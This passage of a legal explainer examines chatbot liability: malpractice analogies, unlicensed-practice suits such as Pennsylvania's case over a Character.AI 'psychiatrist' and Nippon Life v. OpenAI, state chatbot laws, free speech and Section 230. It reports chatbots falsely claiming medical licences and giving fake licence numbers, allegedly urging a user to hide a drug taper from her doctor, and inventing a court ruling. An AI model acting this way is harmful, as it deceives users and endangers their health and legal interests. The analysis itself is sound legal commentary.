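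Under these rules, ChatGPT should have warned Wan fully, refused to give her a schedule and referred her to her doctor. OpenAI would not have needed to monitor her more closely, because she had already typed in the relevant information. She expressed worry about the taper at least 158 times, according to a New York Times analysis cited by 凤凰网, so there was a pattern to notice. The analogy is weaker in other respects, since a pharmacist can phone the prescribing doctor and ChatGPT had no such doctor to call. Pharmacists' duties also concern drugs, so they offer little guidance on the tenderness in Winters's groin. A nurse on a telephone advice line would be a closer comparison for his case.

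The standards diverge further if the facts of Wan's case change slightly.

| Standard | As her parents allege | If ChatGPT had also given one clear warning | If every competing model wrote the same schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable clinician | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Reasonable AI developer | Depends on OpenAI's testing and records | Same, with a stronger defence | Harder to prove, but possible |
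| Best available model | Breach if better models refused | Breach if better models refused | No breach |
| Pharmacist | Breach | Arguable, since the schedule was still dangerous | Breach |

### When no doctor stands in between

Under the long-standing learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug must warn doctors about its risks but usually need not warn patients. The doctor knows the patient, weighs the risks for her and explains what she needs to know.

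Courts make exceptions to the rule when no doctor fills this role. In 1968 the Ninth Circuit required a polio vaccine maker to ensure that warnings reached people vaccinated at a mass immunisation clinic, because no doctor there assessed each person's risk. In 1999 New Jersey's supreme court refused to let a company rely on the rule for a contraceptive it had advertised directly to women.

An AI company that sells a diagnostic tool to hospitals could argue that it only has to warn the doctors who use it. OpenAI can hardly make that argument about ChatGPT, because people consult it on their own. Wan did have a doctor, but ChatGPT allegedly advised her to withhold information from that doctor, so OpenAI would struggle to rely on the doctor's judgement.

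If OpenAI must warn users directly, the next question is whether its warnings were adequate. Winters says GPT-4o's only label told users that it could make mistakes and that they should check important information. He also says that reminders to see a doctor became rarer as his conversations grew longer. Etkin and Joralemon report that medical disclaimers also became rarer across the industry, falling from 26 per cent of AI responses in 2022 to under 1 per cent in 2025.

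The learned intermediary rule may also protect lamotrigine's maker. In most states, the company has met its duty if it warned doctors about stopping the drug, even when a patient plans the taper with a chatbot and no doctor can pass the warning on. American patients receive a printed guide with lamotrigine that tells them not to stop without talking to their doctor. OpenAI could cite the guide as evidence that Wan knew the risk.

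### What the doctor risks

A doctor who relies on AI remains responsible for the treatment. If Wan's neurologist had copied the same schedule from a chatbot, her parents could have sued him for malpractice. ArentFox Schiff warn that clinicians who "rubber stamp" AI assessments risk negligence claims, and that hospitals and clinics must supervise the tools they authorise.

Doctors take less legal risk for now when they ignore a correct AI recommendation, if other competent doctors would have made the same decision. That could change as the tools improve. In 1974 Washington's supreme court held two eye doctors liable for failing to test a young woman for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test patients under 40. The test was simple, cheap and harmless. A lawyer could make the same argument about software that checks a prescription for dangerous interactions in seconds. But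 the ruling is unusual, and most courts let the profession set the standard of care. A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has reason to wait until colleagues adopt a tool.

A doctor might also face a claim for not asking what a chatbot had told the patient. Doctors already ask about herbal supplements and over-the-counter drugs because patients often forget to mention them. Roughly a third of American adults use chatbots for health questions, so experts may soon testify that a competent doctor asks about chatbot use too. Asking could have saved days in the bromide case, where doctors learned late that their patient had consulted ChatGPT.

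It might not have helped Wan, who allegedly received advice to conceal the taper. If she misled her doctor, that would weaken any claim against the doctor. Still, the doctor knew she had declined a blood test. California's supreme court ruled in 1980 that a doctor must explain the dangers of refusing a recommended test. The case concerned a woman who died of cervical cancer after not having a smear test. Wan's appointment was probably in Washington state, where that ruling is not binding. But OpenAI may ask a jury to assign part of the blame to her doctor, even though her parents are not reported to have sued one.

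### Should courts extend malpractice to chatbots?

The argument for extending malpractice law starts with the patient. Wan was no more able to check a tapering schedule from a chatbot than one from a doctor. According to Winters, OpenAI says that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT for medical advice each week. The company is answering questions that people would otherwise take to doctors, but it does not have to meet the same standard. Judges would also have less work defining a standard of care, because neurologists can already explain what good advice about lamotrigine is.

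The lack of a relationship is also a practical problem. A doctor who takes on a patient has to follow up, keep records and refer her to someone else when necessary. It is hard to say what those duties would mean for a user who asks one question and closes the app. There is also no agreed standard of care. A court could apply the clinician's standard, but it would then have to decide whether a general-purpose chatbot must match a specialist in every field.

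Fear of malpractice claims could also lead companies to make their chatbots refuse medical questions, which would hurt people without a doctor most. Winters wants a court to order similar refusals for questions about diagnosis and treatment, with no way for users to get around them. Yet he began researching his symptoms online because he felt doctors had dismissed them. Etkin and Joralemon argue that refusing all questions about drug interactions would push people towards less reliable sources. There is little good evidence on where people go after a chatbot refuses, or whether they come to more harm.

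This objection is weaker against a duty like the pharmacist's, which would suit drug questions better than a full malpractice standard. A pharmacist who refuses to fill a dangerous prescription can still answer the customer's questions. Under a similar duty, ChatGPT could not have given Wan the schedule, but it could have told her whether lamotrigine affects speech, why stopping it can bring on seizures and what to ask her neurologist.

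## Is a chatbot that gives medical or legal advice practising without a licence?

Bowen Wan's parents allege unlicensed practice. Unlike malpractice, this doesn't depend on how good the advice was. Licensing law reserves certain titles and work for licence holders, so an unlicensed person can break it even by giving excellent advice that harms nobody. A state agency usually enforces the law by asking a court to order the person to stop, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges in serious cases.

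### Titles and reserved work

A typical licensing statute forbids people without a licence to claim a protected title, such as physician or attorney at law. An unlicensed man who puts "MD" after his name on an office door breaks this rule even if he has not yet seen a patient. The statute also forbids unlicensed people to do the profession's work, so a person who diagnoses strangers for a fee is practising medicine even if he never calls himself a doctor.

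An investigator can easily establish whether a chatbot claims a professional title by asking whether it has a licence, saving the answer and looking up the number. It is much harder to identify work reserved for licensed professionals, because the definitions are so broad. Pennsylvania defines medicine as the art and science of curing disease and preserving health, which taken literally includes a relative's advice to take honey for a cough. In Illinois, practising law includes "all advice to clients" on legal matters. Nobody enforces these definitions literally. Courts tend to look at whether the adviser took a fee, tailored the advice to one person and invited that person to rely on it. ChatGPT tailors its advice closely to each user, but most users pay nothing and OpenAI tells them not to rely on it.

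Suppose a chatbot tells the woman taking alprazolam that it is a psychiatrist and that she can stop taking it on Friday. A regulator could prove the false title with a screenshot. If the chatbot had not claimed to be a psychiatrist, the regulator would have to persuade a judge that its advice was the practice of medicine and that the company was practising it.

### A psychiatrist called Emilie

In February 2026 Pennsylvania set up a task force to look for chatbots posing as licensed professionals. A state investigator opened a free Character.AI account and searched for "psychiatry". According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), he chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

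He typed that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The character, Emilie, mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could judge whether medication would help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, to be registered in Britain and to hold a Pennsylvania licence, for which it gave an invalid number. By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

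The State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies on 1 May 2026. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids unlicensed people to practise medicine, to purport to practise it or to "hold forth as authorized" to practise it. The board relies mainly on the title and licence number, and does not argue that anything the character wrote about depression was bad medicine. It does not have to show that anyone was injured. It asks for an order to stop, but no fine or damages.

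Character.AI told NPR that its users create the characters for entertainment and that every chat carries a prominent notice to treat what the characters say as fiction, according to Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026). The law firm Dechert says the company also argues that a user who knows a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. That would be a good defence against a patient suing for fraud, but a weaker one against the board, which can win without showing that anyone relied on the character. The company may do better by arguing that a character in a story does not "hold forth" as a doctor any more than an actor in a hospital drama does, although an actor doesn't answer viewers' questions about their own symptoms.

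The company could also blame the user who created Emilie. A commentator quoted by TechTarget expects the company to cite Section 230's protection for user-written content. However, Character.AI's own system, not the user who wrote Emilie's description, generated the licence number when the investigator asked.

A reporter tried the investigator's method on popular chatbots other than Character.AI, as White (2026) describes in *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors*. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi all gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers, whereas ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed. The Replika character first declined to give advice and recommended a health care provider, and gave a number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. That result is less troubling than Talkie's, because a user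 who gives such an instruction knows the doctor is invented, while one who finds a ready-made doctor with more than 1,300 followers, as on Talkie, may not.

No ruling in the Pennsylvania case had been reported by early December 2026. The company's bankruptcy in October probably does not stop the case, because the freeze on lawsuits has an exception for governments enforcing public safety and licensing laws. The sale of the business may matter more, because if Pennsylvania wins an order against the old company, it may have to argue about whether the order binds the new owner. Character.AI announced in December that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a group of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, told the bankruptcy court they want any buyer to remove characters that pose as doctors, therapists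 or attorneys.

### The settlement that ChatGPT helped to reopen

The leading case about legal advice grew out of a dispute over disability benefits. Graciela Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA, whose staff had disability cover from a separate insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. In 2021 the insurer stopped paying her benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. She sued, and in January 2024 she settled, giving up all her claims in return for a payment. The court dismissed her suit with prejudice, so she could not bring it again.

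A year later she regretted the settlement, and her lawyer told her the case could not be reopened. In its complaint, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and that ChatGPT answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. A judge denied the motion in February 2025, finding that "second thoughts" were not a valid reason.

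By the insurer's count, she also filed 21 other motions, eight notices and statements and a subpoena in the closed case. She then added the insurer to a second lawsuit, where she filed 44 motions and similar papers, along with 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. One request cited a federal ruling that does not exist, though ChatGPT produced a summary of it when asked.

Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. It wants $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order forbidding OpenAI to practise law in Illinois. Depending on its wording, such an order could take away legal help that other people in the state find useful.

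Besides unlicensed practice, Nippon claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement and helped her abuse the court process. Rules against unlicensed practice exist mainly to protect clients and courts, and the client here has no complaint. In a court filing, Dela Torre described ChatGPT as a tool for people like her who have no lawyer. Yet she may have lost more from its advice than Nippon did, since she dismissed lawyers who had told her correctly that the case was over. Self-represented litigants can also be penalised for a chatbot's mistakes. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) cites a Missouri appeals court that ordered one to pay $10,000 over invented cases in a frivolous appeal.

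Nippon's choice of statute is puzzling, because Illinois has a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, calls that law the obvious fit for a company, but Nippon relies on the older Attorney Act, whose drafters had unlicensed individuals in mind. Nippon may have chosen the Attorney Act because it lets a court award actual damages.

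In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a person and does not use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill", according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. The wording follows a test the Supreme Court of Illinois has used since 1931, under which advice is legal practice if giving it takes any degree of legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judges in her cases should be the ones to deal with bad arguments.

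Kalish objects that OpenAI is inconsistent when it praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice but describes it as a program that merely predicts words. The two positions are not quite contradictory, since a book of legal forms also helps people in court without practising law. But a form book can't read a lawyer's letter and conclude that the lawyer is manipulating his client. Kalish thinks that if a friend without a licence had given Dela Torre the same help, the case against the friend would be clear.

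Nippon replies that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its tool. This seems right for unlicensed practice but is less convincing for the claim about the settlement, because Nippon must show that OpenAI knew of the agreement and deliberately induced Dela Torre to break it. Nippon argues that OpenAI knew of the agreement through its monitoring and that its training of the model establishes intent. But training a model to keep users engaged is very different from intending that Dela Torre break her settlement.

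The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and no decision had been reported by early December.

### When a book or a program practises law

When courts faced similar questions about older products, they looked closely at how far the help was tailored to the individual. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed the sale of *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of instructions and legal forms, over the objections of a lawyers' association. The author gave every reader the same text and advised none of them personally.

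Legal software has fared worse in court. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked users questions and filled in legal documents for them, was practising law. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit reached the same conclusion about a bankruptcy website that chose which of a user's possessions to list as protected from creditors. Both courts held the business behind the software responsible, so OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a person may not help it much. The help ChatGPT gave Dela Torre was also more personal than anything these programs could offer.

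Within months of the Texas ruling, however, the state legislature exempted software with a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court set the ruling aside. If Nippon won, Illinois could pass a similar exemption for chatbots.

Two rulings from 10 February 2026 suggest that judges do not regard chatbots as lawyers. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026), an article by the lawyer Eran Kahana, describes both. In New York, Judge Jed Rakoff held that a criminal defendant's conversations with Claude were not privileged, partly because privilege requires a relationship with a licensed professional who is subject to discipline. In Michigan, a judge ruled that a woman representing herself did not have to give her opponent her ChatGPT material, and treated the chatbot as her tool. Users who get lawyer-like advice from a chatbot therefore can't be sure of the confidentiality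 that normally comes with a lawyer's advice.

Kahana thinks unlicensed practice is the wrong claim. In his view, whether ChatGPT practised law matters less than whether OpenAI could foresee this use and failed to build in controls. He would treat the missing controls as a design defect and require systems to refuse to give "tailored legal conclusions" whatever the user types. That rule would have stopped ChatGPT from telling Dela Torre that her lawyer was wrong, but it would also stop a chatbot from telling a tenant that her landlord had given her too little notice.

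### OpenAI's rule about licensed advice

OpenAI's usage policies, revised on 29 October 2025, prohibit "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Many people took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering such questions. OpenAI replied that the model's behaviour had not changed and that its earlier policies had similar restrictions.

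The policy is a rule for users. On a literal reading, the woman taking alprazolam breaks it when she asks how to stop and follows the answer, but OpenAI does not, even though its system wrote the answer. The rule may help OpenAI argue that she misused the product. It may also hurt the company, which can hardly say it never expected people to seek medical or legal advice after writing a rule about it.

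Nippon uses the policy in this second way, alleging that OpenAI knew people were using ChatGPT for legal help and did not prohibit it until October 2025, nine months after Dela Torre began. If earlier versions already restricted such advice, that part of the argument is weaker. But an older rule would also mean that OpenAI had known about the risk for longer and still left the model able to draft her motions. Kahana's point that a sentence in the terms is not a safeguard applies in either case.

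### Laws written for chatbots

Several states have passed new laws instead of waiting for courts to extend old statutes to chatbots. These laws differ in whether they regulate what a chatbot is called or what it does.

| Law | Rule | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, HB 1806 (August 2025) | Nobody may offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | Up to $10,000 per violation |
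| Nevada, AB 406 (July 2025) | Companies may not suggest that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, or offer one specifically programmed to do so | Division of Public and Behavioral Health | Up to $15,000 per violation |
| Utah, HB 452 (May 2025) | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are not human; limits on advertising and on selling users' health data | Division of Consumer Protection | Up to $2,500 per violation |
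| California, AB 489 (January 2026) | AI systems and their advertising may not imply that a licensed person is providing health care or advice | The licensing board for the profession concerned | Existing penalties for false health titles; each use counts separately |
| New York, S7263A (bill; passed the Senate in May 2026) | Liability for chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 per day |

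Illinois has the strictest law. A therapist there may use AI to write notes or schedule appointments, but may not let it conduct therapy with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. The law exempts self-help material that does not purport to be therapy. After states began to act, the mental health app Earkick stopped describing its chatbot as a counsellor and started calling it a chatbot for self-care. Changing the label may satisfy a law about titles, but it should not be enough in Illinois if the chatbot still conducts therapy.

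Utah permits mental health chatbots and regulates them. It gives a company a legal defence if the company files a detailed safety policy with the state and follows it.

None of these laws deals well with ChatGPT. Nevada's ban on systems "specifically programmed" to provide care fits a therapy app better than a general-purpose chatbot. California's law would have covered Emilie if the same conversation had taken place there, but it would not cover an answer about sedatives if nothing in it implied that a doctor had written it.

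New York's bill would prevent companies from escaping liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine, which is one of Character.AI's main defences. But Dechert notes that the amended version no longer lets users sue. At $15,000 a day, a company that continued one violation for a year would owe the state about $5.5 million.

### What a licensing violation does for an injured user

Licensing boards can hold a company to account, but this doesn't compensate injured users. To recover damages, a user has to bring her own claim based on the violation. Scott Winters tries to do this by arguing that breaking the licensing laws was negligence per se.

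A 1926 decision by New York's highest court exposes a weakness in this argument. A chiropractor with no licence to practise medicine had left a woman paralysed, and the judges held that the missing licence did not show that he had treated her carelessly. Whether someone holds a licence does not settle whether they gave proper treatment. New York's legislature later reversed this rule for medicine, so a patient there can now use the lack of a licence as evidence of negligence if the unlicensed treatment caused the injury. A court that followed the older reasoning would require Winters to prove that ChatGPT's advice was bad, which he must do for his other claims anyway.

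### How far a state can go

Advice consists of words, so a ban on giving it can conflict with the First Amendment. A ban on falsely claiming to hold a licence is easier to defend than a ban on doing work reserved for licence holders, because the Constitution gives little protection to false statements that mislead customers.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled against two California notice requirements for pregnancy centres that oppose abortion. Licensed centres had to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion, and unlicensed ones had to disclose that they had no licence. The Court refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with weaker protection, but it said states can still regulate professional conduct that happens to involve speech, as malpractice law does. It objected to the notice for unlicensed centres partly because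 some might have had to print it in 13 languages, which could drown out their own message. An AI company could use that reasoning against a long compulsory disclaimer, though Utah's short notice that a chatbot is not human should be easier to defend.

*Chiles v. Salazar* moved the law further in the speaker's favour. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, challenged the state's ban on trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, as it applied to therapy that consists only of talking. In 2026 the Supreme Court sided with her, holding that the ban restricted her speech because of the viewpoint she expressed and that the lower courts should have applied a more demanding test. If talking therapy is speech, a company could argue that Illinois restricts speech when it bans AI therapy. Illinois could reasonably reply that its law applies whatever view of the patient's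 problem the chatbot expresses. The ruling also left licensing itself in place.

Lower courts disagree about how much free-speech protection personal advice deserves. Ronald Hines, a Texas vet, advised pet owners by email and telephone without first examining their animals, although state law required an examination. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled that this advice was speech and that Texas could not punish him for it. In New York, the nonprofit Upsolve wanted to train volunteers without law licences to help people answer debt collection suits. A trial judge protected the programme in 2022. In 2025 the Second Circuit agreed that the advice was speech but held that the judge had applied too strict a test to the licensing rules, and sent the case back. Both cases involved advice given by people, so an AI company would first have to show that its chatbot's output deserves the same protection.

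Professions also have a financial interest in these rules. Kalish describes an 1842 New Hampshire law that let any citizen over 21 practise law. Lawyers later faced competition from corporations that did legal work, and Illinois banned corporate practice in 1917. Protecting clients was a real concern too, and an Illinois court had cited the "unskillfulness of pretenders" as early as 1841. Health professions have behaved similarly. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered people without dental licences to stop whitening teeth. Those people charged less than dentists did. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board was not immune from competition law. A medical board that sues an AI company deserves some of the same suspicion, although Pennsylvania's case over a fake licence number is hard to explain as protecting doctors' fees.

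A broad ban would mainly hurt people who cannot afford professional advice. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough with 92 per cent of their substantial civil legal problems. Pierga reports that people without lawyers brought half of the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025. Many already use AI. Two studies cited by Kalish detected AI-generated text in more than 18 per cent of self-represented litigants' filings. Some courts have decided to provide AI themselves. Alaska's court system, for example, is working with a technology company on a chatbot for people without lawyers.

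A ban on false titles would take nothing useful from these people, because a chatbot's answer about an eviction notice is no better when the chatbot claims to be an attorney. They would lose that answer under a ban on personal legal advice. Dela Torre's case is a poor guide to how much such a ban would hurt them, because she had a lawyer who had already told her the truth.

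## Do free speech, Section 230 or the terms of use protect the company?

A family may have good evidence of a defective design or a breach of duty and still lose if the company has a separate legal defence. AI companies can argue that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, that Section 230 shields them from liability for it, or that the user agreed to terms that limit any claim. A company that wins on one of these defences at the start of a case doesn't have to hand over its internal records or face a jury.

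### Free speech

The First Amendment restricts only the government, but a court's award of damages counts as government action, so publishers, musicians and game makers have used the amendment to defeat suits over suicide and violence. In the Ozzy Osbourne case, the California appeals court held that the First Amendment protected his song because he had not aimed it at bringing about an immediate suicide. In 2002 a federal appeals court rejected claims against the makers of video games and a film that a 14-year-old had enjoyed before he shot three schoolmates dead in Kentucky, partly because damages would burden protected speech. A song or game reaches millions of people, a few of whom are dangerously vulnerable, and an artist who had to pay for how those few reacted might publish nothing.

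A chatbot has no constitutional rights, but the company behind it can argue that its users' rights protect the chatbot's replies. In 1965 the US Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to Americans who asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the recipients, not those of the senders abroad. In Megan Garcia's case, Character Technologies similarly argued that its users had a right to receive its characters' messages.

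Chatbot makers may also have free speech rights. In 2023 the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson argued that the First Amendment generally protects AI output, because companies shape what their models write and because users have a right to read it. EFF, a digital rights organisation, warns that without this protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

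### What Judge Conway left open

Judge Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), the defendants had compared their characters to those in video games and to people on social media. Conway found that they had not explained how a language model's output resembled these in ways that matter under the First Amendment.

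She left open whether the output was speech. The defendants could have raised the question again after both sides had gathered evidence, but the parties reported their settlement on 7 January 2026, and the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida closed the case.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman says Conway was plainly wrong, because stringing words together is what speech means. He thinks the only reasonable question for a court is who the speaker is. He partly blames the defendants for the confusion, because they relied on listeners' rights and so avoided saying who had spoken. He is also uncomfortable celebrating a listener's right to receive messages when the listener was allegedly addicted to them and then killed himself. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also calls the ruling a mistake.

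TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief that a model's output lacks human intent and should not count as speech, just as copyright law does not protect work without a human author. Garcia made a similar argument, citing a 1989 flag-burning case in which the Supreme Court asked whether the person meant to convey a message. According to the National Constitution Center, Character Technologies replied that this test does not apply to "pure speech". The company's argument is stronger, because courts ask about intent to decide whether an act such as burning a flag is expressive, and they usually don't need to do so for words.

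A rule that chatbot output is never speech would also go much further than the families need. A state could use it to stop chatbots from discussing abortion or criticising the governor. Garcia also made a narrower argument, that even if the output was speech, the First Amendment did not protect messages this harmful (Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025)).

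### Speech that the First Amendment does not protect

The Constitution does not protect words that are an integral part of a crime, such as an instruction to a hired killer. In 2019 Massachusetts's highest court upheld Michelle Carter's conviction for urging her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her free speech defence on this ground.

William Melchert-Dinkel posed as a suicidal nurse in online chats and urged strangers to kill themselves. In 2014, Minnesota's supreme court held that the state could punish him for assisting a suicide, which could include giving instructions, but that its bans on encouraging or advising suicide violated the First Amendment. If other courts followed this reasoning, Adam Raine's parents would have a stronger case over the information about methods that ChatGPT allegedly gave him than over its sympathetic tone. The plea to "come home" that Sewell Setzer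 received would be harder to treat as assistance.

Plaintiffs in the shooting cases can cite a 1997 ruling about *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. After a man followed it to murder three people, a federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals. No AI company will concede that, and carelessness does not amount to the crime of assisting a suicide or a murder. The exception may therefore cover the words in a chat log but not the company's own conduct.

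Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting, has told a federal court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling on the point has been reported.

### Can a family sue over the design instead?

Families can try to avoid the free speech problem by suing over how the product works rather than over its content. This approach succeeded in the social media litigation. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *P.F., et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc., et al* (2025), Judge Kuhl refused to end Kaley's case before trial on free speech or Section 230 grounds. She reasoned that a feature such as endless scrolling can harm a user whatever the posts contain, and let the jury decide whether the features or the posts had harmed Kaley.

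Kuhl's reasoning, like Conway's distinction between design and content, suits age checks better than sycophancy, which a company can fix only by changing what the chatbot writes. Goldman rejects that distinction, arguing that an app's design is itself expression. He cites a case about Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, in which an Illinois court dismissed addiction claims for several free speech reasons. The court held that protections "do not disappear simply because expression is impactful".

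Goldman also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking an age check, since the First Amendment forbids the government to require one. That argument became weaker a month after Conway's ruling, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with a large share of sexual material harmful to minors. The decision covers pornography rather than chatbots in general, but Garcia's complaint was partly about sexual conversations with a 14-year-old.

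### Section 230

Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from someone else. The service loses this protection if it is "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of" the information. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* quotes a ruling that applied this exception to LiveRamp, which sells files of information about people. The court treated LiveRamp as a creator of the files.

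An AI company could argue that its model creates nothing in this sense. The model learned from text that other people wrote, and it writes only when a user prompts it. Search engines also select and shorten other people's text, and Section 230 protects them. Collin Walke, a data privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts tend to apply the protection as broadly as possible, and that some have asked only whether the company's algorithm was "content neutral".

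In *Defamation by chatbot*, Baughman (2026) says the argument that a chatbot only rearranges existing text should fail when the false information did not exist before the chatbot produced it. Baughman has an interest in the question because she represents Robby Starbuck, an activist who is suing Google over false statements by its AI. But she cites Volokh, who also rejects the argument, even though he thinks the First Amendment generally protects AI output. He points out that people also build sentences from words and patterns they have met before, and they are still liable for libel. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that it does not protect AI companies, according to Brown in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. GZERO Media reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated text "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or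 digesting content".

Suppose the woman taking alprazolam asks a chatbot how to stop, and it shows her a forum post by a stranger who claims to have stopped overnight without trouble. Section 230 would probably protect the company for showing her the post. But if the chatbot itself tells her that she can stop on Friday after two years on the drug, the company's system is at least partly responsible for creating that statement, even though her question prompted it. Under the statute, partial responsibility is enough for the company to lose protection.

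### Has a court ruled on generated text?

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports that no court had decided by October 2025 whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. The closest ruling since then, in *Bouck v. Meta*, is about advertising. Investors who lost money on Chinese penny stocks after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram alleged that Meta's own AI tool had written some of the text. On 24 March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss their claims on Section 230 grounds. He wrote that the scammers had supplied the inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

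On the same day, the judge dismissed a similar suit, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman (2026) reads *Bouck* as a sign that Section 230 may rarely apply to new text from a model. In June, however, the judge dismissed the *Bouck* investors' case because federal securities law barred it. By arguing that Meta helped write the false statements, they had in effect brought a securities fraud claim under the wrong law. The securities-law bar would not apply to families suing over a suicide.

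The judge was Richard Seeborg, who is also hearing the case brought by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate against OpenAI. His reasoning should apply more strongly to ChatGPT, which composes whole conversations, than to a tool that polishes a customer's advertisement. But he ruled only on a motion to dismiss, and Judge Schulman does not have to follow him. In August, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still described the legal position of chatbots that give advice as unsettled.

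Companies may be reluctant to rely on Section 230 because it protects them only for other people's content, while a free speech defence can treat a chatbot's replies as the company's own expression. TikTok had recommended a "blackout challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who then died attempting the challenge. In 2024 the Third Circuit held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it. Defendants can plead inconsistent defences, and they can partly avoid the conflict by basing their free speech argument on listeners' rights. But Google did not include Section 230 among its three arguments when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's case.

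Meta and TikTok relied on Section 230 against thousands of suits over social media addiction. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled 3–0 against them, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026). OpenAI seems to have a weaker claim to that protection, because most of what ChatGPT produces was not written by other people, unlike the posts that Meta and TikTok host.

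### Whom the terms of use bind

Terms of use typically warn that answers may be wrong, set a minimum age, forbid certain uses and send disputes to arbitration. OpenAI cited several such terms in its response to Adam Raine's parents, saying that users under 18 needed a parent's consent, that its rules prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and that users accepted the service at their own risk. OpenAI also uses his breach of the terms to argue about what caused his death, but the terms matter as a contract only if they bind the person suing.

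Minors can usually cancel their contracts. In California they can do so until they turn 18 and for a reasonable time afterwards. If a minor dies within that period, his heirs or the representative of his estate can cancel. Adam was 16, so his parents can probably cancel any terms he accepted. In 2024 a California appeals court let a boy who had bought items in the video game *Apex Legends* avoid the game's arbitration clause by canceling his agreement. Some courts elsewhere have been less willing to allow this, reasoning that a child can't keep the benefits of a service and reject its conditions.

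Terms of use bind adults more firmly than minors. Zane Shamblin was 23, so any valid terms he accepted apply to the survival claim that passed to his parents. Their wrongful death claim belongs to them, and states disagree about whether a dead person's arbitration agreement covers such a claim. California courts have generally held that it does not, except in medical malpractice cases, while the supreme courts of Texas and Florida have held that it does. The terms do not bind people who never used the chatbot, such as Suzanne Adams, or a medical board or attorney general.

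Even a valid contract can't waive every claim. In 1963 California's supreme court refused to enforce a liability waiver that a hospital had made a patient sign on admission, because he needed treatment and had no power to bargain. In 2007 the same court ruled that a waiver didn't protect a city from liability for gross negligence after a disabled girl drowned at its summer camp. California courts also generally refuse to enforce waivers of strict product liability. ChatGPT is less of a necessity than a hospital, so OpenAI could argue that the 1963 case doesn't apply. That argument would be stronger against a student who wanted help with an essay than against someone who couldn't afford a doctor.

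### What a disclaimer can do

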